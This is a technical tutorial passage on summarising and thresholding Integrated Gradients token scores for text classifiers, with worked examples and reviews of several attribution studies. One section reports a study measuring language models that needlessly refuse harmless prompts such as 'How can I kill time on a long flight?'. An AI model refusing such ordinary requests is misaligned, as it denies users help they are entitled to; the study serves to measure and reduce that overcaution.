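If "great", "plot" and "dull" have scores of +3.0, +0.1 and −2.5, the net sum is 0.6 and the absolute mass, the sum of the absolute values, is 5.6. Adding the net sum to the absolute mass and halving the result gives 3.1, the total of the positive scores. Subtracting the net sum from the absolute mass and halving the result gives 2.5, the total size of the negative scores.

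A net sum near zero can mean that no word mattered much or that strong words cancelled. These invented texts have the same net sum:

| Text | Scores | Net sum | Absolute mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, plot, awful | +3.0, +0.1, −3.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| the, plot, continues | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The classifier's output is equally uncertain for both texts, but deleting one word from the first could change the prediction, while the second contains little evidence of any kind. A user who looks only at the net sum would miss this difference, and could have found that sum without Integrated Gradients by comparing the classifier's outputs for the text and the baseline.

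The absolute mass has no upper limit, even when the output is a probability. Suppose two words contribute +10 and −10 to the only logit of a linear classifier. The logit stays at 0 along the whole path, so the probability stays at 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, so the words score +2.5 and −2.5. We therefore cannot read a score of 0.7 as 70% of the probability when the text also contains opposing words.

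### Joining word pieces

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, most users still want one score for the word. If "unwatchable" becomes "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of +0.8, −0.5 and −0.5, and the rest of the text adds +1.0, the output rises by 0.8.

| Rule | Score for "unwatchable" | Total for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Maximum | +0.8 | 1.8 |
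| Signed maximum | +0.8 | 1.8 |

Of the sum, the mean and the signed maximum of a word's piece scores, only the sum preserves completeness. The mean has the same sign as the sum but understates the contribution of words with many pieces. For example, a word with three pieces of +0.4 each gets a mean of 0.4 and ranks below a single-piece word with +0.6, although it contributed twice as much. The signed maximum is the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign kept, and it can have the opposite sign to the word's total contribution.

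Attribution libraries combine token scores differently by default. Interpreto gives each word the mean of the scores of its pieces, according to its documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. Inseq uses the signed maximum for groups of tokens, as the code in its *aggregation functions* shows. Anyone comparing results from the two should first set both to the sum.

Joining also changes the absolute mass, because scores with opposite signs cancel. The three pieces of "unwatchable" have a mass of 1.8, but the joined word has a mass of 0.2. Two masses are comparable only if both are computed over pieces or both over words.

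A similar choice comes earlier, when a program reduces each token's vector to one number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* compared the L2 norm with the mean on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The norm gave better comprehensiveness in most cases. On sufficiency, most differences were small, and Integrated Gradients with the mean did best when the explained output was the model's loss. The ranking of methods in such tests therefore depends partly on how the vectors are reduced.

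### Special tokens

Most classifiers add tokens that the user never typed, such as start and end markers. If these have non-zero scores and a program hides them, the visible scores no longer add up to the change in output. Keeping the markers unchanged in the baseline avoids this problem by giving them scores of zero. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that process both text and images.

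Padding tokens also score zero if the baseline consists of padding. Captum's film-review tutorial pads short reviews to seven tokens and uses a padding baseline, so the extra tokens do not affect the totals, though they could with another baseline.

This solution does not work for gradient norms, which ignore displacement. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, list the tokens with the highest gradient norms in several comments that BERT labelled toxic. The top five often included the start marker and the separator that BERT adds at the end. They left out these markers and punctuation when they listed the top terms for groups of texts.

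### Rescaling and text length

Programs often rescale a profile before displaying it. The Captum tutorial divides each score by the length of the score vector, √(Σᵢ aᵢ²), which would give displayed scores of +0.77 for "great", +0.03 for "plot" and −0.64 for "dull". The tutorial also displays the sum of the rescaled scores, here 0.15, as the "attribution score" of the whole text. This sum is not the change in output. A text consisting only of "great" and one consisting only of "plot" would both get an attribution score of 1, although their logits rise by 3.0 and 0.1 respectively.

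Dividing the size of each score by the absolute mass gives each token's share. "Great" has 54% of the mass, "plot" 2% and "dull" 45%. Jiang and colleagues used such shares to examine how the model Qwen2.5-VL rated the concreteness of the word "nature" from 1 to 5. When the word was shown with a plain white image, the image had 0.2% of the mass and the model answered 3, close to the human average of 2.92. With a photograph from Wikimedia instead, the image had 9.9% and the model answered 5.

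Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied more on the image. However, the image's share can rise either because the image gained attribution or because the text lost it. They also computed attributions for the logit of whichever answer the model gave, so the two profiles are for different outputs, "3" and "5". The calculation used only eight steps and covered one word. Their larger tests, in which photographs often made ratings of abstract words less accurate, provide stronger evidence.

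Length affects most of these quantities. If the average size of a token's score stays the same, the absolute mass grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and each token's share shrinks. For n independent scores that vary around zero, the typical size of the net sum grows only with √n, so the ratio of net sum to absolute mass falls roughly as 1/√n, from about 0.2 for 25 tokens to about 0.1 for 100. Real scores are not independent, but a long text can still appear to contain more conflicting evidence than a short one simply because it has more tokens.

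| Quantity | Within one text | Between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed score without rescaling | Comparable | Comparable for the same classifier, target class, output and type of baseline |
| Net sum | One number per text | Comparable under the same conditions |
| Score divided by the vector's length | Comparable | Shows the pattern, not the size of the effects |
| Share of absolute mass | Comparable | Shows the pattern, but shares shrink with length |
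| Absolute mass | Comparable for parts of similar length | Comparable for texts of similar length |

Even unscaled scores need some care, because the model's output on a baseline can change with the baseline's length. Ebert and colleagues warn that raw scores are not directly comparable across texts, so they scale each text's scores to unit length. This makes sense for the gradient norms they used, since saturation can shrink all the norms in a text at once, but with Integrated Gradients it discards the units that make the scores comparable.

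### Punctuation among the top tokens

Some profiles give high scores to tokens that seem to carry no evidence, such as punctuation. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) used DistilBERT and 9,842 sentence pairs from a language inference dataset. They took the four highest-scoring tokens in each pair, because human annotators had marked about four words on average. Under Integrated Gradients, roughly 10% of these tokens were punctuation. Gradient times input gave a similar figure, but the plain gradient, LIME and a version of SHAP did not show the same preference.

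Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model used full stops as evidence, since nearly every input contains two of them whatever its label. They suggest that some methods find the approximate location of a signal rather than the exact word, so a full stop may score highly because an important word is nearby. Similarly, in 1,951 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", where the plain gradient selected the noun, gradient times input selected the determiner 899 times. Methods also agreed more about which phrases mattered than about which tokens did, even after allowing for the higher agreement expected by chance.

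A simpler possible explanation is that the Integrated Gradients scores are very noisy and the other methods are better at avoiding full stops. The inputs had 24.4 tokens on average, so two full stops make up about 8% of the tokens. Choosing four tokens at random would select almost as much punctuation as Integrated Gradients did.

The study used the ferret toolkit to test "Integrated Gradient" and "Integrated Gradient × Input" separately. The second corresponds to Integrated Gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it. A switch in ferret's code controls whether the averaged gradient is multiplied by the displacement, and the code sums over the embedding entries in either case. Without the multiplication, a token's score is just the sum of the averaged gradient's entries. Roughly 10% of the tokens selected by each version were punctuation.

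The study's harsher conclusion, that Integrated Gradients is unreliable, applies mainly to the version without multiplication, which most people would not call Integrated Gradients. On a scale where 0.5 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement, that version agreed with other methods at 0.58 to 0.59, below the 0.60 it reached with a shuffled copy of its own scores. The version with multiplication reached up to 0.64 with other methods, compared with 0.58 for its shuffled copy.

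Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, later measured preferences for particular words and for particular positions separately, first on artificial data and then on a task of detecting causal relations in real text. When they compared two Transformers, a model with a high bias of one kind had a low bias of the other. So a preference for certain words or positions may come from the model as well as from the attribution method.

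### Strength and direction within a segment

Net sum and absolute mass can also describe part of a text, such as a sentence or paragraph. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* combines them into two measures for a segment S with N tokens:

strength(S) = Σ |aᵢ| / √N

consistency(S) = |Σ aᵢ| / Σ |aᵢ|

Strength measures how much the segment influenced the output in either direction. Consistency is 1 if all the scores have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. These invented segments have the same strength:

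| Scores | Absolute mass | Strength | Net sum | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, +0.5, +0.4, +0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| +0.6, −0.5, +0.4, −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Both measures still depend on length. Dividing by √N removes only part of the effect of length on strength, so if every token has a score of size 0.5, a segment of 4 tokens has a strength of 1 and a segment of 16 has a strength of 2. Consistency is always 1 for a single token and tends to fall as segments get longer.

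The researchers developed the measures for the long chains of reasoning that language models write before answering math questions. They split each chain at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and scored every token for its effect on the correct answer. About 30 to 40% of the segments held 80% of the total strength. They aimed to train a model only on the important segments, which they took to be those with high strength and a consistency that was not extreme.

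The researchers kept tokens with negative scores because a wrong attempt can be a necessary step towards the right answer. The scores in the opening segments, for instance, often had a negative sum, even though these segments set out the problem. The researchers regarded very high consistency as a sign of shallow text, such as an unneeded explanation of an answer already found. Of the segments they rejected for high consistency, 72% came after the chain first reached the correct answer.

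They tested these choices by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different selections. The first accuracy column shows results when the model always chooses its most probable next token, and the second shows the average over randomly sampled answers. Both are in percent.

| Material used for training | Accuracy, most probable | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 50.8 |
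| Tokens with the highest signed scores | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Tokens with the highest absolute scores | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments with high strength | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Segments with high strength and moderate consistency | 46.9 | 51.7 |

Absolute scores did better than signed scores in both columns, but with sampling they were no better than random segments, so the support for keeping negative tokens is weak. The consistency measure added little accuracy, although it shortened the average answer from 14,715 to 13,506 tokens in the first setting. For a text classifier, the two measures could help find sentences that contain strong evidence on both sides, but this experiment gives no evidence that such sentences matter more to a classification.

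### Combining scores across a dataset

One profile cannot show whether a classifier treats a word the same way everywhere. The usual remedy is to collect all the scores of a word over many texts and average them. The choice of average matters, as these invented words show:

| Word | Occurrences | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute score | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1,000 | +0.01 each | +0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
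| not | 200 | +0.8 in half, −0.8 in half | 0 | 0.8 | 160 |
| masterpiece | 5 | +1.2 each | +1.2 | 1.2 | 6 |

The signed mean understates the influence of "not", which mattered in every text but in different directions, so its positive and negative scores offset each other. The sum ranks "film" above "masterpiece" only because "film" is common. The means can rank a rare token highly, even though five occurrences are little evidence for a general rule. Reporting the signed mean, the mean absolute score and the number of occurrences together avoids most of these mistakes.

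*TopEx* (2023) sums the absolute Shapley values of each word and optionally divides the sum by the word's count. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes an average for methods that only mark words as decisive or not. This average is the share of a word's occurrences that the method marked, so a word that occurs once and is marked gets the same value as a word marked in all 500 of its occurrences.

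Another way to prevent cancellation is to separate the scores by sign first. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) puts features that favoured the label "AI" in one collection and features that favoured "human" in another, then looks for words that are unusually common in either. Grouping the explanations by the purpose of each utterance produced phrases that did better in deletion tests than phrases from the whole dataset. A general list of influential words can therefore omit words that matter in a particular kind of text.

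### Aggregated saliency maps

Ebert and colleagues compared the token scores of whole texts instead of averaging scores word by word. They converted each text into a vector with one entry for every token in BERT's vocabulary. Each entry holds the token's score, or the score with the largest absolute value if the token occurs more than once. They kept the five highest entries, set the rest to zero, scaled the vector to unit length, and grouped similar vectors into clusters.

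They applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative. One of the five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms, because its reviews contained ratings such as "4 / 10". With gradient norms, 98% of the reviews in this cluster contained a rating, and the cluster included half of all the reviews that did. With Integrated Gradients, only 13% of the reviews in the best cluster contained a rating, and the cluster included 16% of all the reviews that did. This was barely better than chance, since about 10% of the sampled reviews contained a rating. Integrated Gradients did much better on SST-2 sentences with a planted shortcut, where it put 85% of the affected sentences in a cluster that contained no other sentences, compared with 100% for gradient norms.

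Ebert and colleagues used the same vectors to list words to which the classifier was sensitive. They averaged each token's entries over all toxic comments in the training data and took the ten tokens with the highest averages. They then inserted these words, one at a time, into non-toxic comments and masked them in toxic comments.

| Source of the words | Rise in toxicity after insertion | Fall after masking |
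|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient norms | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Association with the toxic label in the data | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| A published list of identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The insertion test also shows the direction of the effect, which the norms do not. But the vectors do not record word order, so this method cannot find a rule that depends on which word comes first.

### Frequency adjustment and needless refusals

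Common words such as "the" can crowd out more informative ones when a user collects top tokens from many texts. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, reduced their weight by dividing each score by the word's frequency in English:

adjusted score = IG score / frequencyᵝ

They set β to 1. They wanted to find words that make language models refuse harmless requests, such as "How can I kill time on a long flight?". For each of 25 models, they trained a smaller classifier to predict whether the model would refuse a prompt, and applied Integrated Gradients to that classifier. Another model then wrote new harmless prompts around the three tokens with the highest adjusted scores. To keep the prompts varied, they used each token at most 50 times.

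This produced 450,000 prompts. Words related to theft and insults ranked highly for several model families, while "sneak" and the word ending "ians" stood out for the Qwen and Gemma families. The scores explain only the small classifiers, but Pu and colleagues measured the final refusal rates on the language models themselves.

The adjustment keeps the signs but destroys completeness, and it is very strong when β = 1. Suppose a word with a frequency of 1% has a score of 0.5, and a word with a frequency of 0.001% has a score of 0.001. Their adjusted scores are 50 and 100, so the rare word ranks first although its contribution was 500 times smaller. With β = 0.5, the adjusted scores would be 5 and 0.3. A fragment such as "ians" rarely occurs as a separate word, so its high rank may be partly due to the division by frequency. The adjusted scores are useful for suggesting words to test, but not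 for measuring how much a word contributed.

### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) used average scores to find and reduce a fault in a toxicity classifier. Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, of which 9.7% were toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Over the whole test set, the average Integrated Gradients score was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual" and 0.071 for "queer", compared with −0.002 for the average word in the vocabulary. Because the output was a probability, "gay" raised the predicted toxicity by about 27 percentage points on average, relative to the baseline.

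To change this, Liu and Avci added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here tᵢ is the desired score for token i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They set tᵢ to zero for a list of identity terms and left all other tokens unpenalised. Calculating the scores during training increased the training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes with 50 integration steps, or to 6 minutes with 10 steps.

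They compared the penalty with two alternatives, one that gave comments with identity terms more weight in training and one that replaced all identity terms with a single token. To measure fairness, they filled templates such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …" with different identity terms. The gaps in the table are the absolute differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate, summed over all terms, so zero is ideal.

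| Measure | Ordinary training | More weight | Replacement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of "gay" | 0.272 | 0.353 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Accuracy on real comments | 95.5% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Gap in false positives, templates | 2.77 | 2.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gap in false negatives, templates | 3.51 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Training directly rewarded the fall in the average score to zero, so the fall is not evidence of success by itself. The template results are independent evidence that the network treated the terms almost equally after training. It gave "I am gay" a probability of 0.141 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.144. Replacing the terms also removed the gaps but lowered accuracy on real comments.

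A word may have a high average score because the test comments that contain it are often insulting. The templates avoid this problem by holding the rest of the sentence constant. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the people who wrote the templates may have introduced their own biases. Their method also needs a list of terms prepared in advance, and it can make the classifier miss comments that use an identity term as an insult.

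## Choosing a threshold for influential tokens

A threshold turns an attribution profile into a short list of influential tokens, which a user can highlight, test or compare with another method's list. Completeness does not justify any particular threshold. The choice affects how many tokens make the list and whether any of them opposed the target class. It can also affect comparisons between attribution methods. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that, on images of skin, the measured performance of several versions of Integrated Gradients varied with the threshold, while LIME's ranking stayed the same.

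### One review under different rules

Suppose the target class is "positive" and Integrated Gradients gives these invented scores to the review "The plot was dull , but the acting was superb and moving .":

| The | plot | was | dull | , | but | the | acting | was | superb | and | moving | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −1.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

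The scores add up to +2.00, and the absolute mass is 5.10. Common rules give these lists:

| Rule | Cut-off | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3, signed | Three tokens | superb, moving, but |
| Top 3, absolute | Three tokens | superb, dull, moving |
| 10% of text length, absolute | One token | superb |
| Fixed value, absolute | Above 0.1 | superb, dull, moving, but, acting |
| Quantile over a dataset, absolute | Above 0.60 (invented) | superb, dull, moving |
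| Mean ± 1 standard deviation | Above 0.84 or below −0.53 | superb, dull |
| Median ± 3 scaled deviations | Above 0.49 or below −0.39 | superb, dull, moving |
| 80% of absolute mass | Smallest set that reaches 80% | superb, dull, moving |
| Signed peaks | Above both neighbours and the mean | but, acting, superb, moving |

**Top-k.** "Dull" has the lowest of the thirteen scores, so a signed ranking puts it last and "but" takes third place. Sorting by absolute value moves "dull" to second. The signed list shows which words supported "positive", and the absolute list shows which words had a large effect in either direction. With k = 3, both rules return three tokens even for a text in which no word matters.

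One option is to select a fixed percentage of each text's tokens, so that a long review gets more than a headline. Pruthi and colleagues used 10%, according to a 2024 study by Kamp and colleagues. This rule assumes that the number of important tokens grows with the length of the text. That assumption fails for a 200-token review whose label depends entirely on "3 out of 10", where the 10% rule would select 20 tokens.

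One option is to select every token whose score exceeds a fixed value. Camburu and colleagues used 0.1, according to *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023). This method can select no tokens at all, which is correct for a text without influential words. But the selection depends on the scale of the scores. If the classifier is linear with a single logit of 0 on the baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies every score in the review by 0.19. "But" and "acting" then fall below 0.1. Kamp and colleagues add that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so the same value selects too few tokens from long texts.

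**Quantile.** This rule sets the cut-off using the scores from many texts. The cut-off in the table is 0.60, on the assumption that 95% of the absolute scores in a collection of reviews are below that value. The same cut-off applies to every review, so some reviews may contribute many tokens and others none.

**Mean and standard deviation.** The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.68. "Moving" falls 0.04 below the upper cut-off, largely because "superb" and "dull" inflate the standard deviation, which would be only 0.24 without them. More extreme scores for the strongest words make it harder for other influential words to qualify.

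**Median and absolute deviation.** The median score is 0.05. Half of the tokens lie within 0.10 of it, so the median absolute deviation is 0.10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed scores, and three of these scaled deviations come to 0.44. Extreme scores hardly affect the result. If "superb" had a score of 19 instead of 1.90, the cut-offs would stay the same, but the rule based on the mean and standard deviation would no longer select "dull". The median rule fails when more than half of the scores are identical, for example when a text contains many padding tokens with scores of zero. The deviation is then zero, and the rule selects every token with a different score.

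**Share of absolute mass.** "Superb" has 37% of the absolute mass and "dull" has 27%. Adding "moving" brings the total to 80.4%, just above the 80% target. A target of 70% would select the same three tokens, but 90% would add "but" and "acting". The list gets longer when the mass is spread more evenly across many tokens.

*AdapLeR* (2022) similarly adjusts for length. It speeds up a classifier by removing low-scoring tokens between layers, using a cut-off of η/n, where n is the number of tokens and η is a setting for each layer. With an η of 1, the cut-off is the share each token would have if the mass were spread evenly. For the review, that share is 7.7%, so *AdapLeR* would keep "superb", "dull" and "moving" and remove "but", which has 6.9%.

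A threshold can also apply to phrases. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), which turns scores into written explanations, compares a phrase's average score with the average of the text's highest-scoring tokens. In the review, the top five signed scores average 0.67. The phrase "superb and moving" averages 0.92, so it qualifies even though "and" scores only 0.06.

### Peaks and dynamic k

Peak detection treats the attribution profile as a series and selects each token whose score is higher than both adjacent scores and the text's mean score. Kamp and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to let the number of selected tokens, k, vary with the text and the attribution method.

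In the review, "dull" is a trough, so the rule excludes it. It also lowers the mean from 0.28 to 0.15, so "acting" qualifies with a score of only 0.20. A strong opposing word therefore makes it easier for weak supporting words to qualify. Applying the same rule to the absolute scores selects "dull", "superb" and "moving".

The local condition avoids highlighting several neighbouring tokens for what may be one signal, but it can split a phrase. If "not" and "bad" had scores of 0.9 and 1.0, only "bad" would qualify, although the reader needs both words to understand the prediction.

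Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on the language-inference task from their punctuation study, where human annotators had marked four words on average (standard deviation three). The first column of numbers below gives the average k for this rule, and the second gives the average k for Kamp and colleagues' 2024 refinement, which compares each peak with the mean of the positive scores only.

| Scores | Peaks above the mean | Peaks above the mean of positive scores |
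|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, without multiplication by displacement | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, with multiplication | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain gradient | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The 2023 paper's figure of 7.3 for "Integrated Gradient" is for the version without multiplication, so the figure for the standard method is 5.7.

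Random scores would also produce an average close to 7.3. If the scores are independent noise with a symmetric distribution, a token has a one-in-three chance of exceeding both neighbours, and seven-eighths of such peaks lie above the middle of the distribution. In a text of 24 tokens, roughly the average length here, 22 tokens have two neighbours, and about 6.4 of them would qualify. The peaks in this version's profiles may therefore be mostly noise.

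Dynamic k gave only small gains over a fixed k. For Integrated Gradients without multiplication, it raised agreement with the other methods by 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 compared with fixed values of one, two, three and four tokens, and made no difference compared with five. For gradient times input, the gain fell from 0.10 over a fixed value of one token to 0.01 over five. These figures are totals over several pairs of methods, so the average gain per pair was smaller.

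Longer lists also agree more by chance. Kamp and colleagues measure agreement between two methods as

agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × (tokens selected by both) / (tokens selected by either)

Two random selections of 16% of the tokens, about four in a typical text, have an expected agreement of about 0.54. At 30%, about seven tokens, this rises to about 0.59. Selecting seven tokens instead of four could therefore raise agreement without identifying better tokens.

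The 2024 study guards against this problem by comparing each method's scores with a shuffled copy. When the cut-off was the mean of the positive scores, every method agreed with the other methods at least as much as with its own shuffled copy, though some only tied. For Integrated Gradients with multiplication, agreement with other methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the shuffled copy.

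Kamp and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for the height of a peak. Two standard deviations above the mean was so strict that the average k was close to or below one for every method. The median of the positive scores gave reasonable numbers of tokens, but several methods again failed the comparison with their shuffled scores.

In the example, the positive scores average 0.355, so "but", at 0.35, just misses the cut-off, and the list shrinks to "superb" and "moving". These are sensible tokens to list as support for "positive", but the list still contains no opposing evidence. A user can find opposing tokens by reversing all the signs and applying the rule again, which gives "dull".

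Kamp and colleagues preferred cut-offs that selected about as many tokens as the annotators had. This makes explanations closer in length to human ones, but a classifier may rely on one token, or on ten, where people would mark four.

### Quantile and top-k cut-offs in ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of setting a cut-off across a dataset. Its system describes what groups of neurons do inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that generates text. The prompts were questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and each prompt token's score was its gradient-times-input contribution to a neuron's activity.

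The comparison worked as follows:

1. Put brackets around the tokens whose scores exceed the cut-off.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the bracketed tokens have in common.
3. Give only this description and the plain prompts to a second language model, and ask it to predict the scores.
4. Measure the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

The top-k rule used the k-th highest score in the whole dataset as the cut-off. The quantile rule used the highest percentile from a fixed list that still highlighted at least k different pieces of text. Arora and colleagues tried both with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The quantile rule with k set to 1 gave the best descriptions.

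A possible reason is repetition. The questions differ only in the city, so the four highest scores could all belong to the word "capital" in four different questions. The top-k rule would count these as four tokens, while the quantile rule would count them as one piece of text and lower its cut-off until other text appeared. But this difference largely disappears when k is 1, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

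The result favours a strict cut-off for describing a pattern across many texts, but it does not show which tokens matter in a classifier's individual prediction. The test also measures how useful the highlights are to another language model. Raising the number of candidate descriptions from 5 to 20 brought substantial gains too.

ADAG uses a different kind of threshold, keeping a neuron for analysis only if its contribution exceeds 0.5% of the output under study. This cut-off suits a network with a huge number of neurons, but in the thirteen-token review it would be 0.01 (0.5% of the total of 2.00), and every token would pass.

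Arora and colleagues left the marker at the start of each text out of these scores. In the later layers, it received most of the attribution, probably because of attention sinks. Including such a marker could distort several of the rules above. For example, it could take up most of an 80% share of the mass, leaving room for few or no actual words.

### A different length for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose the number of tokens by masking the highest-scoring token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, running the classifier each time. They select the number at which the class probabilities differ most from those for the full text. They measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

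They tested this on film reviews, news articles, medical abstracts and a reading-comprehension task, using BERT and two related models. The limit was 10% of the text for the medical abstracts and 20% for the other datasets. The average selection fell from these limits to 16% on the reviews and news articles, 15% on reading comprehension and 7% on the medical abstracts.

For Integrated Gradients, the shorter selections had these scores relative to a fixed length, where 1.0 means no change and higher is better:

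| Measure | Reviews | News | Reading comprehension | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, separate tokens | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Comprehensiveness, one continuous phrase | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Sufficiency, separate tokens | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The benefit was greatest for continuous phrases, where a fixed length often means including unimportant neighbouring tokens. Sufficiency fell when the selected tokens were separate, because the classifier received fewer words. Comprehensiveness improved partly by construction, since the rule selects the length with the largest effect and comprehensiveness measures almost the same effect.

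Choosing the attribution method separately for each text helped more than choosing only the length. On news articles, it raised comprehensiveness to 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the best single method and 0.27 for choosing only the length.

The result also depends on whether the tokens are in signed or absolute order. Suppose the classifier for the thirteen-token review is linear, with a logit of 0 on the baseline, and masking a token removes exactly its score. With a limit of three tokens, the logits are:

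| Tokens masked | Signed order | Logit | Absolute order | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 2.00 | | 2.00 |
| 1 | superb | 0.10 | superb | 0.10 |
| 2 | moving | −0.70 | dull | 1.50 |
| 3 | but | −1.05 | moving | 0.70 |

When tokens are masked in order of absolute score, the logit changes most after the first token, "superb", because masking "dull" then reverses most of the effect. The rule therefore selects only "superb". When tokens are masked in order of signed score, the logit keeps falling while tokens with positive scores remain, so the rule selects as many tokens as the limit allows.

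### Selecting shortcut tokens for debiasing

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a threshold to try to make BERT rely less on shortcuts, such as treating "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. They trained one classifier, scored the tokens in each training text with Integrated Gradients for the correct class, and treated the three highest-scoring tokens in each text as shortcuts. They then trained a second classifier with a penalty for giving different predictions on the full text and on a copy with those three tokens masked.

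This top-3 rule ignores the sign because Li and colleagues took the L2 norm of each token's path-integrated vector. In the thirteen-token review, it would probably select "superb", "dull" and "moving". All three are legitimate evidence about a film, and "dull" does not support the prediction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can select legitimate evidence, and give the word "excellent" as an example.

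To fix this, they masked the tokens only some of the time. A small network predicted the label from the three tokens alone, and the probability of masking them increased with its confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent. HANS, Symmetric and PAWS are test sets on which common shortcuts give wrong answers.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Always masking | Sometimes masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (language inference) | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
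| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Both versions improved the results on HANS and PAWS, with little loss in performance on the ordinary test sets. But Li and colleagues did not try other numbers of tokens, or three tokens chosen at random, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain depended on the threshold.

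The small network reached 97.25% accuracy on MNLI after training on only 2,000 examples, but the three tokens had been selected using the correct label. The selection may therefore have leaked information about the answer, so the network's accuracy does not prove that the tokens were shortcuts.

Counting the selected words over the whole dataset gives more useful evidence. In MNLI, "not", "no" and "never" were strongly associated with contradiction, while "the", "and" and "can" were associated with one sentence following from another. There is no obvious reason for a word such as "the" to support either answer, so it is a better candidate for a shortcut than "excellent" in a film review.

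### Why a gradient norm has only an upper cut-off

Signed scores allow two cut-offs, one for tokens that raised the output and one for tokens that lowered it, and the two can be different distances from zero. For example, a moderator who wants to know why a comment was not labelled toxic might set the cut-off for tokens that lowered the toxicity output closer to zero than the cut-off for tokens that raised it.

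With a gradient norm, tokens below a lower cut-off are those to which the output is least sensitive, not opposing evidence. Sometimes no token can fall below the cut-off, because a norm cannot be negative. For example, if the norms in a text have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a cut-off one standard deviation below the mean is −0.2. Opposing tokens such as "dull" can only appear above the upper cut-off, mixed with supporting tokens. In the dynamic k results, the plain gradient's scores were also never negative, so restricting the mean to positive scores left its average k at 4.6.

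An upper cut-off on norms also needs care, because unimportant tokens can have norms well above zero. In a linear classifier that adds up the embeddings, all the norms are equal, so the smallest set with 80% of the total norm would contain 11 of 13 tokens, while a cut-off above the mean would select none. Gradient norms also don't satisfy completeness, so a token's share of the total norm is not its share of the change in output. Top-k and quantiles over a dataset are easier to justify for norms, provided the user reads the list as "most sensitive", not "most supportive".

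### Statistical tests

The rules so far select tokens with large scores but don't estimate how many of them are false alarms. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) set a cut-off that aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected words that do not matter. They replace each word with a plausible alternative and subtract the new output from the original. If a word is unimportant, the difference should be equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance.

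For a target rate α, they use the smallest cut-off z that satisfies

(1 + number of differences ≤ −z) / (number of differences ≥ z) ≤ α

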